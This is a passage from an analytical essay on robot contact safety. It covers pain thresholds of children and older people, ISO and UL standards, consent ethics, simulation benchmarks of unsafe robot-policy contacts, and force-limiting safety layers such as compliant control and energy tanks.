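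Regulators could also limit the number of injuries across the whole fleet over a short period. At the assumed rate, 10,000 robots with independent faults cause one injury every ten days. Three in one day would happen by chance about once in 18 years. A rule that stops the model after three injuries in a day would cause few false alarms, and it would almost certainly catch the bad update on its first day if people reported their injuries that quickly, but many wouldn't bother to report a bruise. Robots that measured and reported their own overloads would give an earlier signal.

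## Whose body is touched, and whether they agreed

The harm a fleet of robots does also depends on whom they touch. The argument's fifth premise is that these people resemble the volunteers researchers tested and have accepted the contact. The volunteers were healthy adults, and the limits protect trained workers whose employers owe them a duty of care. A household robot will also touch toddlers, grandparents, people just out of hospital, couriers and pets.

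### Children's pain thresholds

Pressure on the forearm starts to hurt four- and five-year-olds at a little over a quarter of the level that hurts adults. In *Mechanical pain sensitivity of deep tissues in children*, Han, Hong and colleagues (2012) pressed a rubber-tipped algometer against the forearms of 505 healthy schoolchildren aged 4 to 11. Each child said "yes" when the pressure began to cause pain or discomfort. On the belly of the muscle, the average threshold was about 7 N/cm² at ages four and five, 13 at six and 19 at nine. Adults in an earlier study of the same muscle averaged 25 on the right arm and 28 on the left.

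These averages over the tip can't be compared with ISO's peak-pressure limits, but the ratio is still useful. If ISO's 160-newton force limit for the forearm muscle fell by the same ratio, it would be about 45 newtons, and the robot's permitted speed would fall in proportion.

The ratio is only rough, because different examiners tested the adults and because the children's threshold nearly doubled between ages five and six, which seems too sudden for growth alone to explain. Some of the youngest children may have said "yes" at the first discomfort while older ones waited for pain. Even so, a regulator has little reason to discount a four-year-old who says that something hurts.

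The study also weakens the excuse for having no limits for children. The robot researchers tested only adults, but in this study a review board let an examiner press on the arms of children as young as four, with the consent of the children and their guardians. No board is likely to approve hitting a child's head with a pendulum, but researchers could probably collect data on slow contact with children's arms and legs.

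Illness can affect pain sensitivity as much as age does. Cornelissen, Donado and colleagues (2014), in *Pain hypersensitivity in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, tested 60 children aged 7 to 17 with arthritis by pressing on the base of the thumb, away from the affected joint. Their median pain threshold was 10.3 newtons, compared with 45.8 in healthy children. Most of the children with arthritis had no active inflammation in the joint tested, and as a group they reported little pain in daily life. A robot's camera wouldn't show that such a child's hand was unusually sensitive.

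### An arm at the height of a child's head

A person's height also changes which limit applies. Suppose the 15-kilogram arm from the earlier calculations reaches across a kitchen 1.3 metres above the floor. It would hit a standing adult 1.8 metres tall in the chest, where its speed limit is 0.54 metres per second.

A ten-year-old about 1.4 metres tall has their forehead at that height. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list ISO's values for the forehead as 130 newtons, a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. ISO doesn't double the force limit for brief impacts to the head. The reduced mass is 15 × 4.4 / 19.4, or 3.4 kilograms, so the permitted speed is

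130 / √(150,000 × 3.4) ≈ 0.18 metres per second.

The arm has to move at a third of the speed, although the robot and its task haven't changed. The head of an adult in a wheelchair is at roughly the same height as a child's, so this problem affects more than families with children.

The formula can even err on the unsafe side for small children. The head of a crash-test dummy representing a three- to five-year-old weighs 2.7 kilograms. Using that mass instead of 4.4 kilograms raises the permitted speed from 0.18 to 0.22 metres per second, because a lighter head gives way more easily. But the same 130 newtons accelerates the lighter head about 60% more, and acceleration is a major cause of brain injury. Anyone who adapts the formula for children therefore has to lower the force limit as well as the mass.

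Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, measured what happens at higher speeds by driving a mobility robot into that dummy and into an adult dummy. The robot weighed 60 kilograms, or 133 with a passenger. It hit the adult dummy in the lower leg, but in most tests it hit the child dummy, which was one metre tall, in the chest or head.

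At 3.1 metres per second, about the pace of a slow jog, the child had a 14% risk of serious head injury. The risk of serious chest injury was 32% with the lighter robot and 51% with the heavier one. The adult's main risk was a broken shin, at 33%. At 1.5 metres per second or less, the tests showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest.

Their computer model predicts a concussion in a child under 18 kilograms if a robot hits the head at just 0.15 metres per second. That is hard to reconcile with the crash tests, in which a blow at 1.0 metre per second scored 10 on a head injury scale where the car industry accepts up to 500. The crash tests are probably the better guide, though the dummy couldn't register internal head injuries.

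### Older people and patients

Healthy older people start to feel pressure pain at about the same load as younger adults. *Age changes in pain perception* (Lautenbacher, Peters and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 studies of pressure pain and found that the average difference between the two groups was almost exactly zero. Older people seemed slightly less able to tolerate strong pressure, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the team left out one study.

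Some parts of the body differ from the average. In *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception*, older adults had a threshold about 20% lower than younger ones at the heel and 18% higher at the base of the spine. In *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values*, adults in their early twenties were more sensitive at the neck than people aged 50 to 70. Among the Korean volunteers whom Park and colleagues tested for robot collisions, those under 30 had lower thresholds than those over 30 at every point on the body. A limit based on pain therefore applies to healthy older people better than one might expect.

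Ribs break more easily with age. *Rib Cortical Bone Fracture Risk as a Function of Age* (Larsson, Blennow and colleagues, 2021) analysed tests in which researchers stretched samples of rib bone from 58 dead donors, aged 17 to 99, until the samples broke. The stretch the bone could withstand fell by about 12% per decade of age. At a stretch of 2%, the risk of fracture is 56% for a 75-year-old, while the paper's fitted formula gives about 2% for a 25-year-old.

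These tests are meant to model car crashes, and a robot that keeps to ISO's chest limit is unlikely to break anyone's ribs. The tests matter here because the onset of pain is supposed to warn of injury. If pain begins at the same load throughout adult life while bones weaken, the margin between pain and injury shrinks with age. Researchers could not detect this from an older volunteer's report of a normal pain threshold.

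Patients differ from healthy people of the same age too. Gouvêa, Anuardo and colleagues (2025), in *Pain thresholds in elderly individuals*, pressed on the shoulder muscle of 230 outpatients aged 60 to 96. Almost half had chronic pain, and their average threshold was 45 N/cm², compared with 55 for the rest. The gap between women (44) and men (63) was larger. The researchers excluded people with cognitive impairment, who make up a large share of care home residents and may be unable to tell anyone that a robot is hurting them. Over a fifth of the outpatients had diabetes, which can dull feeling in the feet, so pain may not warn them that a robot's wheel is pressing on their toes.

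*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial remedy by describing a method that fits a limit to a given mix of men and women. A committee couldn't use it for children or frail people, because the volunteers included neither.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, conclude that acceptable limits depend on the user and the context. Their example is a robot near the head or airway of a premature infant, which would need evidence specific to that patient. They want manufacturers to state the intended users, the task and the permitted kinds of contact whenever they call a robot safe. This is workable in a hospital, where staff know who the patient is. A household robot's manufacturer can name the intended users but can't control who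 visits the home.

### Standards for robots among the public

The main international standard for robots outside industry is ISO 13482, which originally covered "personal care robots". BSI, Britain's standards body, says in a consumer guide that some of the people these robots serve may be vulnerable because of age, illness or disability. But the standard came out two years before the factory limits, and ISO (2014) warned that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts yet existed.

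Where appropriate, the 2014 edition extends to domestic animals and property, which it groups together as "safety-related objects". A risk assessment can therefore include a cat, but nobody has a table of pain thresholds for cats, and a force that a person would barely feel on the forearm could injure a kitten.

The revision covers service robots more broadly, including vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and airport cleaning robots. The 2024 draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* has separate clauses on collisions, intended contact, mental stress, the robot's autonomous decisions and whether people notice the robot. Unlike the 2025 standard for industrial robots, it has no annex devoted to force limits for regions of the body, though it has one on boarding lifts. In June 2026, ISO still listed the final draft as awaiting approval.

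The US standard UL 3300, published in May 2024, covers robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it includes commercial service robots that run without a trained person stepping in. UL Standards & Engagement's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) lists restaurants, grocery stores and banks as typical settings. The trade site I-Connect007 reports that the standard requires speed limits and object detection based on the robot's size, requires lights and sounds to warn people, and addresses vulnerable persons. According to UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024), the standard excludes toys that only children play with.

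Tying the speed limit to the robot's size makes sense when nobody knows who will be in the way. A warning sound helps toddlers less, because they may walk towards it.

Bystanders get less attention than users, a criticism that *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians* makes of safety requirements for mobile robots in general. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. Neither standards writers nor pain researchers have yet produced a recognised set of contact limits for children.

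### Lift doors and powered gates

Regulators have dealt with unplanned contact between machines and the public before. Lift doors, for example, close on people every day without anyone first checking the passengers' age or health.

The European lift standard, EN 81-20, limits the force of a closing door to 150 newtons and its kinetic energy to 10 joules, or 4 joules if the sensor that reopens the door isn't working. EN 12453, the European standard for powered doors and gates, allows a closing gate to strike with up to 400 newtons when the remaining gap is half a metre or less, but the force must fall to 150 newtons within three quarters of a second. For gates that slide or swing sideways, the peak may reach 1,400 newtons in wider gaps, where the gate is less likely to crush someone.

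| Machine | Brief contact | Sustained contact | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift door | 10 J (4 J without a working sensor) | 150 N | Anyone |
| Powered gate, gap of 5 to 50 cm | 400 N for up to 0.75 s | 150 N | Anyone |
| Collaborative application, chest | 280 N | 140 N | Working adults |
| Collaborative application, face | 65 N | 65 N | Working adults |

The limits seem backwards at first, because a lift door may press on a toddler's face with more than twice the force that a robot may use on a trained worker's face. ISO's stalled draft on machinery, which also covers only adults, is even stricter than the robot limit.

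Part of the difference comes from how engineers measure force. Gate testers use an instrument with a stiffness of about 500 newtons per millimetre, 20 times that of the chest in ISO's model. In that model, the peak force of a given blow rises with the square root of stiffness, so a gate that registers 400 newtons on the instrument would hit a chest with roughly 90, as long as its motor stopped in time. A softer surface doesn't reduce the force of sustained contact, because a motor that keeps pushing with 150 newtons applies that force to any surface.

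Doors are also easier to tolerate than you would expect from their force limits. A lift door has a broad edge and always moves along the same track, and people learn as children to keep out of its way. The door limits seem designed to prevent crushing, whereas the factory limits are meant to prevent pain. A robot's hand can come from any direction and may be holding a fork, so 150 newtons would be a bad limit for it.

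The rules for doors are still a useful precedent because they cap the force of a contact without listing the people who might be in the way or requiring their agreement. They also set one limit for the whole body, so the door doesn't have to detect whether it has hit a child's head or an adult's hip.

### Consent, benefit and compensation

If a robot will sometimes hurt people slightly, somebody has to justify this to them. One common argument is that a small imposed harm is acceptable if the person agreed to it, benefits from the activity that causes it, or is compensated afterwards. The volunteers in the pain experiments agreed about as fully as anyone can.

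A factory worker's agreement is weaker, because the worker accepted the job and the training but may not be free to refuse a place beside the robot. The other two conditions partly make up for this. The worker earns a wage and may have less heavy lifting to do, and in countries such as Germany, accident insurance covers injuries at work. The insurers behind the Mainz study therefore had a financial reason to prevent injuries.

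In a home, the person who agrees, the person who benefits and the person who gets hit can easily be three different people.

| Person touched | Agreed to the contact? | Benefits from the robot? | Likely compensation for an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker | Partly, by taking the job | Yes, through wages and lighter work | Accident insurance |
| Robot's owner | Yes, if told about the risk | Yes | A claim against the manufacturer |
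| Owner's child | No, a parent decides | To some extent | A claim that a parent must make |
| Care-home resident | Sometimes only through a relative | Often more than anyone | A claim against the home or manufacturer |
| Visitor or courier | No | Hardly | A claim against the owner or manufacturer |
| Pet | No | Hardly | None that the animal would notice |

The care-home resident is the hardest case. A robot that helps someone get up at night may restore some of their independence, so refusing it because they can't consent could leave them worse off. In medicine, a relative or guardian can decide in the patient's interest. That seems right for a resident who needs the robot's help, but it is less convincing for the resident next door, who only meets the robot in the corridor.

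Compensation helps least here, because contact limits mostly concern harms the size of a bruise, and few people would go to court over a bruise as they might over a broken wrist. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a deeper problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) when he asked why a society shouldn't allow people to harm one another as long as they pay for it afterwards. Part of his answer was that everyone would then live in fear of being next, including those who never get hurt and so never receive anything. A resident who sees the robot knock into a neighbour may start to avoid the corridor, and paying the neighbour wouldn't change that.

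### Small risks that nobody agreed to

If consent were always necessary, most of ordinary life would be forbidden. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, and dog owners don't ask everyone in the park. Society accepts these risks because they are small and come from practices that benefit nearly everyone. On this view, a visitor who is occasionally nudged by a household robot has no more to complain about than a passenger touched by a lift door.

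In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson works out when this reply succeeds. He starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. An absolute right would rule out driving to work, so he looks for a principled exception. He accepts exposing someone to a risk only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A large enough total benefit is not sufficient, he argues, because some people could then carry the risks while others enjoy the gains.

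Driving comes close to meeting this condition, because drivers put each other at a small risk and all of them get to travel. Lift doors meet it more easily, since almost everyone they might bump is there to use the lift.

The risks and benefits of household robots are not yet shared fairly. While few families own one, robots will bump couriers and cleaners who work in other people's homes and have no robot of their own. The exchange would become fairer if robots got cheap enough for most people to own, or if they did work that everyone relies on, such as caring for old people. Children would benefit only partly at best, although they too could receive that care when they are old.

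The legal scholar George Fletcher drew a similar line in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that victims deserve compensation, even if nobody was careless, when someone exposes them to a risk greater than and different from the risks they impose in return. This explains why the owner of a wild animal traditionally pays for any damage it does, while a pet owner often doesn't. Most people have pets, or children and friends who create comparable risks, so the risks roughly cancel out. In 2026, a humanoid in the living room is closer to the wild animal. If Fletcher is right, the owner or manufacturer should pay for visitors' injuries regardless of fault, at least until such robots become common.

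So a lack of consent doesn't rule out all contact, but it does affect where the limit should be. Contact at ISO's limits is painful for most adults. A firm can try to defend those limits to a worker who has had training and can complain to a safety representative, but a visiting four-year-old has neither of these protections. For people who haven't agreed, a regulator should start from the most sensitive people likely to be in the room, which in a home means young children and the sick.

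One objection to such a limit is that it makes the robot slow for everyone, including the disabled owners who need the robot most. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that excessive caution can prevent useful physical interaction. An adult who lives alone and understands the risk could reasonably choose a higher limit so that dinner arrives hot. The choice would cover only that person, so the robot would have to return to the lower limit whenever someone else came within reach.

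## How hard and how often learned policies make contact

A limit, whether a strict one for visiting children or a looser one an adult has chosen, protects people only if the robot keeps to it, and the sixth premise is that it will. Engineers can put a safety layer beneath the policy to enforce the limit, but how often that layer is needed depends on how the policy behaves by itself. The best measurements of that behavior date from 2026, and most come from simulated rooms without people.

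### Unsafe successes in simulation

Developers usually rate a VLA by its success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. That rate includes unsafe successes, in which the robot completes the task but slams into a cupboard or sweeps a salt shaker off the counter on the way. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for unsafe successes in 22,500 simulated trials of 24 policies. Eighteen policies did tabletop tasks from the LIBERO test suite, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and nine did kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa-365 suite, such as opening a drawer. Three policies did both.

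Fan and colleagues checked the trials against eight families of safety requirement. For each family, the table gives the share of applicable trials that broke it. A dash means the suite lacked the necessary data.

| Requirement | Limit | Tabletop trials that broke it | Kitchen trials that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest force in any contact | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | – | 35.6% |
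| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | – | 1.0% |
| Movement of an object not involved in the task | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
| Slip of a gripped object | 2 cm | 0% | – |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m | 0% | 0% |
| Arm touching itself | Never | 1.9% | 3.6% |

A requirement applies only where it makes sense. A robot can't put a wine bottle into a rack without tilting it, for example, so the tilt limit doesn't apply to that task.

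Fifteen of the tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, but they broke at least one requirement in 18 to 28% of all trials. In the kitchen, 38 to 56% of the successful trials were unsafe, depending on the policy. In a pooled set of 18,000 trials, 58% of the failed trials broke a requirement, compared with 22% of the successful ones.

The more capable policies were not much safer. Fan and colleagues ran five of the kitchen policies from the same starting conditions. Success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of trials without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The most successful policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, therefore had the most unsafe successes, at 37.7% of its trials. Someone who chose it for its success rate would get more chores done, but nearly half of those would be done unsafely.

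The tasks may be partly at fault. Every time a policy succeeded in moving an object from a drawer to the counter, it broke a requirement. In the task of starting a microwave, even the safest policy broke a requirement in 57% of its successes. A real microwave button needs only a light push, so either the simulated button is unrealistic or the policies have learned to push it too hard.

### Scoring a push of 201 newtons and one of 500

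Peak forces of 201 and 500 newtons both break the 200-newton ceiling, so a count of unsafe trials treats them alike. Fan and colleagues add a severity score to tell them apart. For force, it is

severity = (F − 200) / 200,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The 201-newton push scores 0.005. The 500-newton push scores 1, because the score stops rising at 400 newtons. Each trial gets the score of its worst violation, and a policy's overall score is the average over all its trials, with safe ones counting as zero.

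Policies can rank differently on severity and frequency. In the kitchen, the policy π0 had the fewest unsafe successes (12.3% of trials) but the worst severity score (0.318). Its successor, π0.5, had more unsafe successes (19.8%) but the best severity score (0.195). Part of the reason is that π0 failed two thirds of its trials, and failed trials count toward the severity score but not toward unsafe successes.

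The score helps to rank policies, but it is a poor measure of harm. Pushing with 400 newtons and moving a salt shaker by a centimetre both score 1. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that equal scores for different requirements don't mean equal harm. Even within the force requirement, a blow of 500 newtons gets the same score as one of 2,000, which would be far more dangerous to a person.

### A 200-newton ceiling in an empty kitchen

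Fan and colleagues use the 200-newton ceiling as a stand-in for ISO's contact limits, although ISO sets different limits for different parts of the body. Two hundred newtons is about three times what ISO allows on the face. On the chest, it exceeds the 140-newton limit for slow contact but is below the 280-newton limit for a brief blow.

They also borrow the factor of two that ISO uses for brief impacts, but they use it to set the force at which a violation counts as fully severe, doubling 200 newtons to 400. They call this a heuristic, and the pain experiments provide no evidence for it. The Fraunhofer group put the onset of bruising at about three times the load at which pain begins, so twice the limit isn't a known threshold for injury either.

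The share of successful kitchen trials counted as unsafe depends heavily on the force ceiling, averaging 71% at 100 newtons, 46% at 200 and 26% at 500. It also matters whether brief forces are counted. In a typical tabletop trial that broke the ceiling, the force stayed above it for one step of the simulation, or 50 milliseconds, compared with four steps in the kitchen. When Fan and colleagues ignored forces that lasted only one step, 64% of the tabletop force violations and 30% of those in the kitchen disappeared, but between 26% and 46% of successful kitchen trials were still unsafe.

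Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, follow ISO's distinction between brief and slow contact more closely. They had two policies turn on a simulated stove and put a coffee pot on it, 50 times each. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 49 times and π0.5 succeeded every time. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded a flat limit of 140 newtons in 42 of its successes and π0.5 in 47, always while a finger pressed the stove's button. The researchers then allowed up to 280 newtons, provided that the force fell below 140 within half a second. OpenVLA-OFT broke this rule in 15 successes and π0.5 in 12, mostly because the robot kept pressing. Most of the successes that exceeded the flat limit therefore met ISO's looser limit for brief contact, but about a quarter of all successes did not.

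We can't use any of these numbers to predict how hard a robot would hit a person, because they come from contact with objects such as a button or a cupboard door. A cupboard door, like the instrument for testing gates, is much stiffer than a chest. If it is 20 times as stiff, a knock that reaches 200 newtons on the door would reach only about 45 on the chest of someone standing against a wall. The simulator also introduces error by computing contact only once per step, which smooths out short peaks. And because the task requires the robot to touch the door, we can learn little from the results about how often it would bump into someone it was supposed to avoid.

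Even so, the results count against the sixth premise when a policy has no safety layer. A steady push exerts the same force on any surface, and these policies often push hard when they meet resistance. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because developers train them to reproduce movements and reach goals, and nothing in that training penalises force. If a drawer trapped someone's fingers, the policy would not have learned to stop pushing.

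### Damage to objects

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, score what happens to the things a robot touches. Each simulated object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses points through rough handling, heat, cold or water. For rough handling, the loss at each step of the simulation is

damage = Λ × max(α·F_knock + β·F_press − threshold, 0).

F_knock is the part of the force that acts along the object's acceleration, and F_press is the rest. The weights α and β reflect how sensitive the object is to each, and Λ sets how fast it loses health above the threshold. Balaji and colleagues choose α, β, Λ and the threshold by hand. A wine glass has a threshold of 15 newtons and loses all its health at one newton above it. A plate has a threshold of 50 newtons and loses 10 points per newton above it.

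They tested GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, on 8 of their 32 simulated household tasks without first training it on those tasks. The table shows 6 of the 8.

| Simulated task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Light a wood fire | 60% | 0% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

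(Every percentage is a multiple of four, which fits 25 trials per task better than the 30 that the paper states.)

GR00T did worse here than the kitchen policies Fan and colleagues tested, probably in part because the thresholds are stricter. A microwave starts to lose health at 100 newtons.

Separate thresholds for each object are more realistic than a single ceiling, much as ISO has separate limits for the face and the forearm. *OopsieVerse* also allows different values for different parts of an object, so a researcher could add a human body and give each region its own limit. But the limits for objects wouldn't carry over to people. *OopsieVerse* models a wine glass as withstanding twice as much steady pressure as sudden force, whereas ISO's table reverses that ratio for a person's chest. A robot that learned to be gentle with glasses could still press too long on a trapped hand.

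### Training policies to avoid violations

Safety scores can also serve as training data. Fan and colleagues had π0.5 attempt ten simulated tabletop tasks, eight times from each of 200 starting arrangements. It completed 1,577 of the 1,600 trials, but 202 of those successes were unsafe. They then formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same starting arrangement, and trained the model to favour the safe one. The model couldn't have learned this from ordinary success scores, because both trials in each pair had succeeded.

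The share of trials without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs (94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%). The success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Simply training the model on more of its own safe successes helped less, with 86% to 88% of trials free of violations.

The improvement is real, but hardly any of it concerns force. Nearly all the unsafe successes in the training data involved moving an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres. In the main evaluation, π0.5 broke the force ceiling in only 1% of trials on this group of tasks. The model learned to stop nudging dishes, but Fan and colleagues tested it only on new arrangements of the same ten tasks, so nobody knows whether it would be as careful in a new kitchen, let alone around people.

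Balaji and colleagues provide better evidence that a robot can learn to be gentle, though their policies were smaller and simpler than a VLA. When they rewarded a simulated robot only for getting a plate to its target, it learned to drop the plate because that was quicker. With a penalty for damage, it put the plate down safely in over 80% of trials, up from almost none without it.

Some of this carried over to a physical robot arm. The researchers trained one policy on demonstrations by people who saw no damage readings while working, and another only on demonstrations that had caused little damage in simulation. Each policy then made 20 attempts at shelving a cereal box or pouring water near a laptop. The first behaved unsafely in 75% of trials and the second in 15%, with similar success rates. Both policies received the objects' positions directly rather than camera images, and the researchers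 checked for spills and toppled bottles but did not measure force.

### Physical robots and human bodies

The physical trials in *SafeVLA-Bench* don't measure force either. Fan and colleagues trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to put groceries in a box with a cheap arm that has no force sensors. The policy succeeded in 26 of 40 trials. One of the researchers judged from video that 4 of those 26 were unsafe because the item slipped or fell before the intended release. These trials confirm that unsafe successes happen outside simulators, but not that the simulated forces are accurate.

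The gentlest contact reported comes from handovers. *ContactRL* (2025) reports 360 trials in which 12 people handed small objects to a physical robot arm run by a learned policy. The contact force stayed below 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram bag, in 95% of the trials. But the people were expecting the robot, the policy was not a VLA, and a safety filter was correcting its movements. The results show that a learned policy can touch people gently under these conditions, but not whether it would do so without the filter or with people who weren't expecting contact.

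*GentleHumanoid* (2025) instead caps the force during training, so that a humanoid learns to yield when someone pushes back. In its worst case, 15 newtons act on a quarter of a square centimetre, which gives 60 N/cm², half of ISO's pressure limit for the chest. That may still hurt, because three quarters of the pain-threshold readings from Fraunhofer's control group were below about 40 N/cm² on the abdomen. Designing to half of ISO's limit therefore doesn't necessarily give a safety factor of two.

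*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) comes closest to testing a VLA on a human body. He, Yuan and colleagues simulated a person lying on a nursing bed, with soft skin and joints that move when pushed. To make the body respond realistically, they pressed a physical robot arm into a care manikin and matched the simulated forearm and abdomen to the readings. In the simulation, the robots had to touch, push or scrub the forearm, upper arm or abdomen.

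The researchers set the force limits by multiplying the Fraunhofer pain data by 0.35 for caution, which gave 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen. The best system, in which a language model chose among scripted movements, completed 102 of 140 trials but stayed within the limits in only 79 of those 102. At the full pain limits, 101 would have passed, so most of the drop is due to the caution factor.

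The VLA, again π0.5, had not been trained for bathing and rarely followed its instructions. In most of its 140 trials it never touched the person, and in 30 it touched a body part the instruction hadn't named. Washing someone requires contact, but the instructions didn't call for these touches, so they resemble incidental contact. Their median peak force was 15 newtons, well below the level at which pain begins in the Fraunhofer data. This is mildly reassuring, though the simulated person lay still and some instructions told the robot to be gentle.

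### What a test of incidental contact would need

Researchers have built some of the parts for a proper test. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) puts simulated human hands and a simulated co-worker in the robot's workspace. Mensah and Kress-Gazit note that it reports how often the robot collides, and a collision rate doesn't show how hard the robot hits. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests whether these models can recognise or predict a collision with a person in short clips. The models only watch the clips, so the test can't measure how a policy would move. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) adds simulated hazards that move while the robot works.

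Data on real contact are harder to find. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) notes that detailed recordings of failures and near misses are scarce, and calls for standard measures of force and violations.

A test of incidental contact would start with a dummy that has force and pressure sensors over its whole surface, padding that matches the stiffness of each part of the body, and joints that let it recoil. Crash-test dummies have some of these features but are designed for much harder blows.

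Testers would also have to record the body region for each contact, because a push of 150 newtons is within ISO's slow-contact limit for the forearm but more than double its limit for the face. The record should include how long the contact lasted, whether the robot trapped the body part, and what the robot was holding.

The dummy would also have to move unexpectedly. If it stands still, a policy can pass the test by steering around it as it would around a chair. A hand is harder to avoid when it reaches for the same cup just after the network has chosen its next batch of movements. If a batch lasts half a second, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres before the policy can respond. A motor could swing the dummy's arm into the workspace at random moments, along paths recorded from real people. Running the same tasks without the dummy would show whether the policy slows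 down when someone is near.

The results should include the number of contacts per hour that someone is within the robot's reach, and how hard each contact is. A single safety rate would hide the difference between a policy that bumps people gently all day and one that hits somebody hard once a month, and these need different remedies.

Such a test would be slow but feasible. If the robot touches the dummy in one trial out of 20, testers need 60,000 trials to collect the 3,000 contacts that would show that fewer than one in 1,000 is an overload. At one minute per trial, one robot running around the clock would need six weeks. Simulation could shorten the test by finding situations where contact is likely, and the physical dummy would measure the force.

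## Keeping to a force limit whatever the policy commands

A robot with a rough policy can still touch people gently if a safety layer between the policy and the motors keeps it from pushing too hard. This is the argument for the sixth premise. An engineer can measure the greatest force a motor delivers, even though no engineer can tell where the arm will go next by reading the network's parameters. The safety layer is also far simpler than the network. If the layer works, a developer can release new policies without changing it, and the contact limits will still hold.

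Most safety layers limit the force on a person indirectly, by limiting something easier to control, such as torque or speed. The protection depends on how closely that quantity tracks the force.

### Light limbs and weak motors

The simplest protection is a light arm. By ISO's speed formula, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms may approach a chest that is free to recoil at 0.93 metres per second, compared with 0.54 for the 15-kilogram arm in the earlier examples. Unlike the protections described below, a light arm still helps when the software has crashed. But any load in the gripper adds to the arm's effective mass. If the light arm picks up a five-kilogram bag of shopping, its limit drops to 0.65 metres per second, which removes nearly three quarters of the gain. Pagliarani and colleagues add that a soft-looking robot can also do harm through a narrow edge or through energy stored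 in its elastic parts.

Weak motors limit how hard the robot can keep pressing. If the hand is 0.7 metres from the shoulder joint and the shoulder motor can deliver at most 45 newton-metres, the hand can push sideways with about 64 newtons, just under ISO's limit for the face. The same torque produces 225 newtons when the arm folds and the hand is 0.2 metres from the joint. The torque cap therefore has to change with the arm's posture. It also does little to soften the first blow, because the moving arm already carries the energy of that blow.

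The main drawback is that the robot can lift less. Sixty-five newtons is the weight of 6.6 kilograms, so an arm that can never push harder than the face limit can never lift more than that. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms), which takes 222 newtons. Engineers could raise the cap just while the robot is carrying something, but the safety layer would then need the load's weight.

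### Compliant control and energy budgets

An ordinary position controller keeps increasing its force until the arm reaches the commanded position. If a person is in the way, the force can rise to the most the motors can deliver. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a direct conflict between following a position and regulating a force.

Compliant control makes the hand behave as if a spring connected it to the commanded position:

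F = K × (x_commanded − x_actual)

With a stiffness *K* of 500 newtons per metre, a hand blocked 10 centimetres short of its target pushes with 50 newtons. If the policy then commands a target 40 centimetres beyond the obstacle, the force rises to 200 newtons. So the layer must also cap the gap between the hand and its target, at 13 centimetres in this case, to stay within the face limit. Lower stiffness makes the hand less precise. A two-kilogram pan that the controller hasn't allowed for would pull the hand 4 centimetres below its target, which is enough to knock over a glass.

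Most of the learning methods that Zhang and colleagues surveyed output a target position, force or stiffness instead of raw motor torques, so engineers can usually put a compliant controller underneath them. But Pagliarani and colleagues point out that the guarantees of such controllers usually concern stability or energy, not injury. One common guarantee is passivity, which means the robot can't give out more energy than it has stored or received. Passivity prevents an arm from swinging back and forth more and more widely when it touches something, but a passive arm can still store enough energy to bruise someone.

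An energy budget, often called an energy tank, limits how much energy the robot can deliver. The layer starts with a fixed number of joules. Every few milliseconds, it multiplies the hand's force by its speed and deducts the energy the robot has delivered. Energy that flows back into the robot from outside refills the tank. When the tank is empty, the layer scales down the commands so that the motors can brake but can't add energy. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi combined such a tank with ISO's speed limit.

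Zanella and colleagues favour energy as a safety measure because it links the robot's movement to the load on the tissue. For brief blows from the 15-kilogram arm, the table shows the energy in the tissue at the force limit and the time from first touch to peak force, which is (π/2)·√(μ/k). Both are calculated with ISO's collision model.

| Body part | Force limit, brief contact (N) | Energy in the tissue at the limit (J) | Time to peak force (ms) |
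|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 | 1.57 | 33 |
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 | 0.52 | 4 |
| Hand, trapped on a table | 280 | 0.52 | 22 |
| Forehead, free to recoil | 130 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Face, free to recoil | 65 | 0.03 | 11 |

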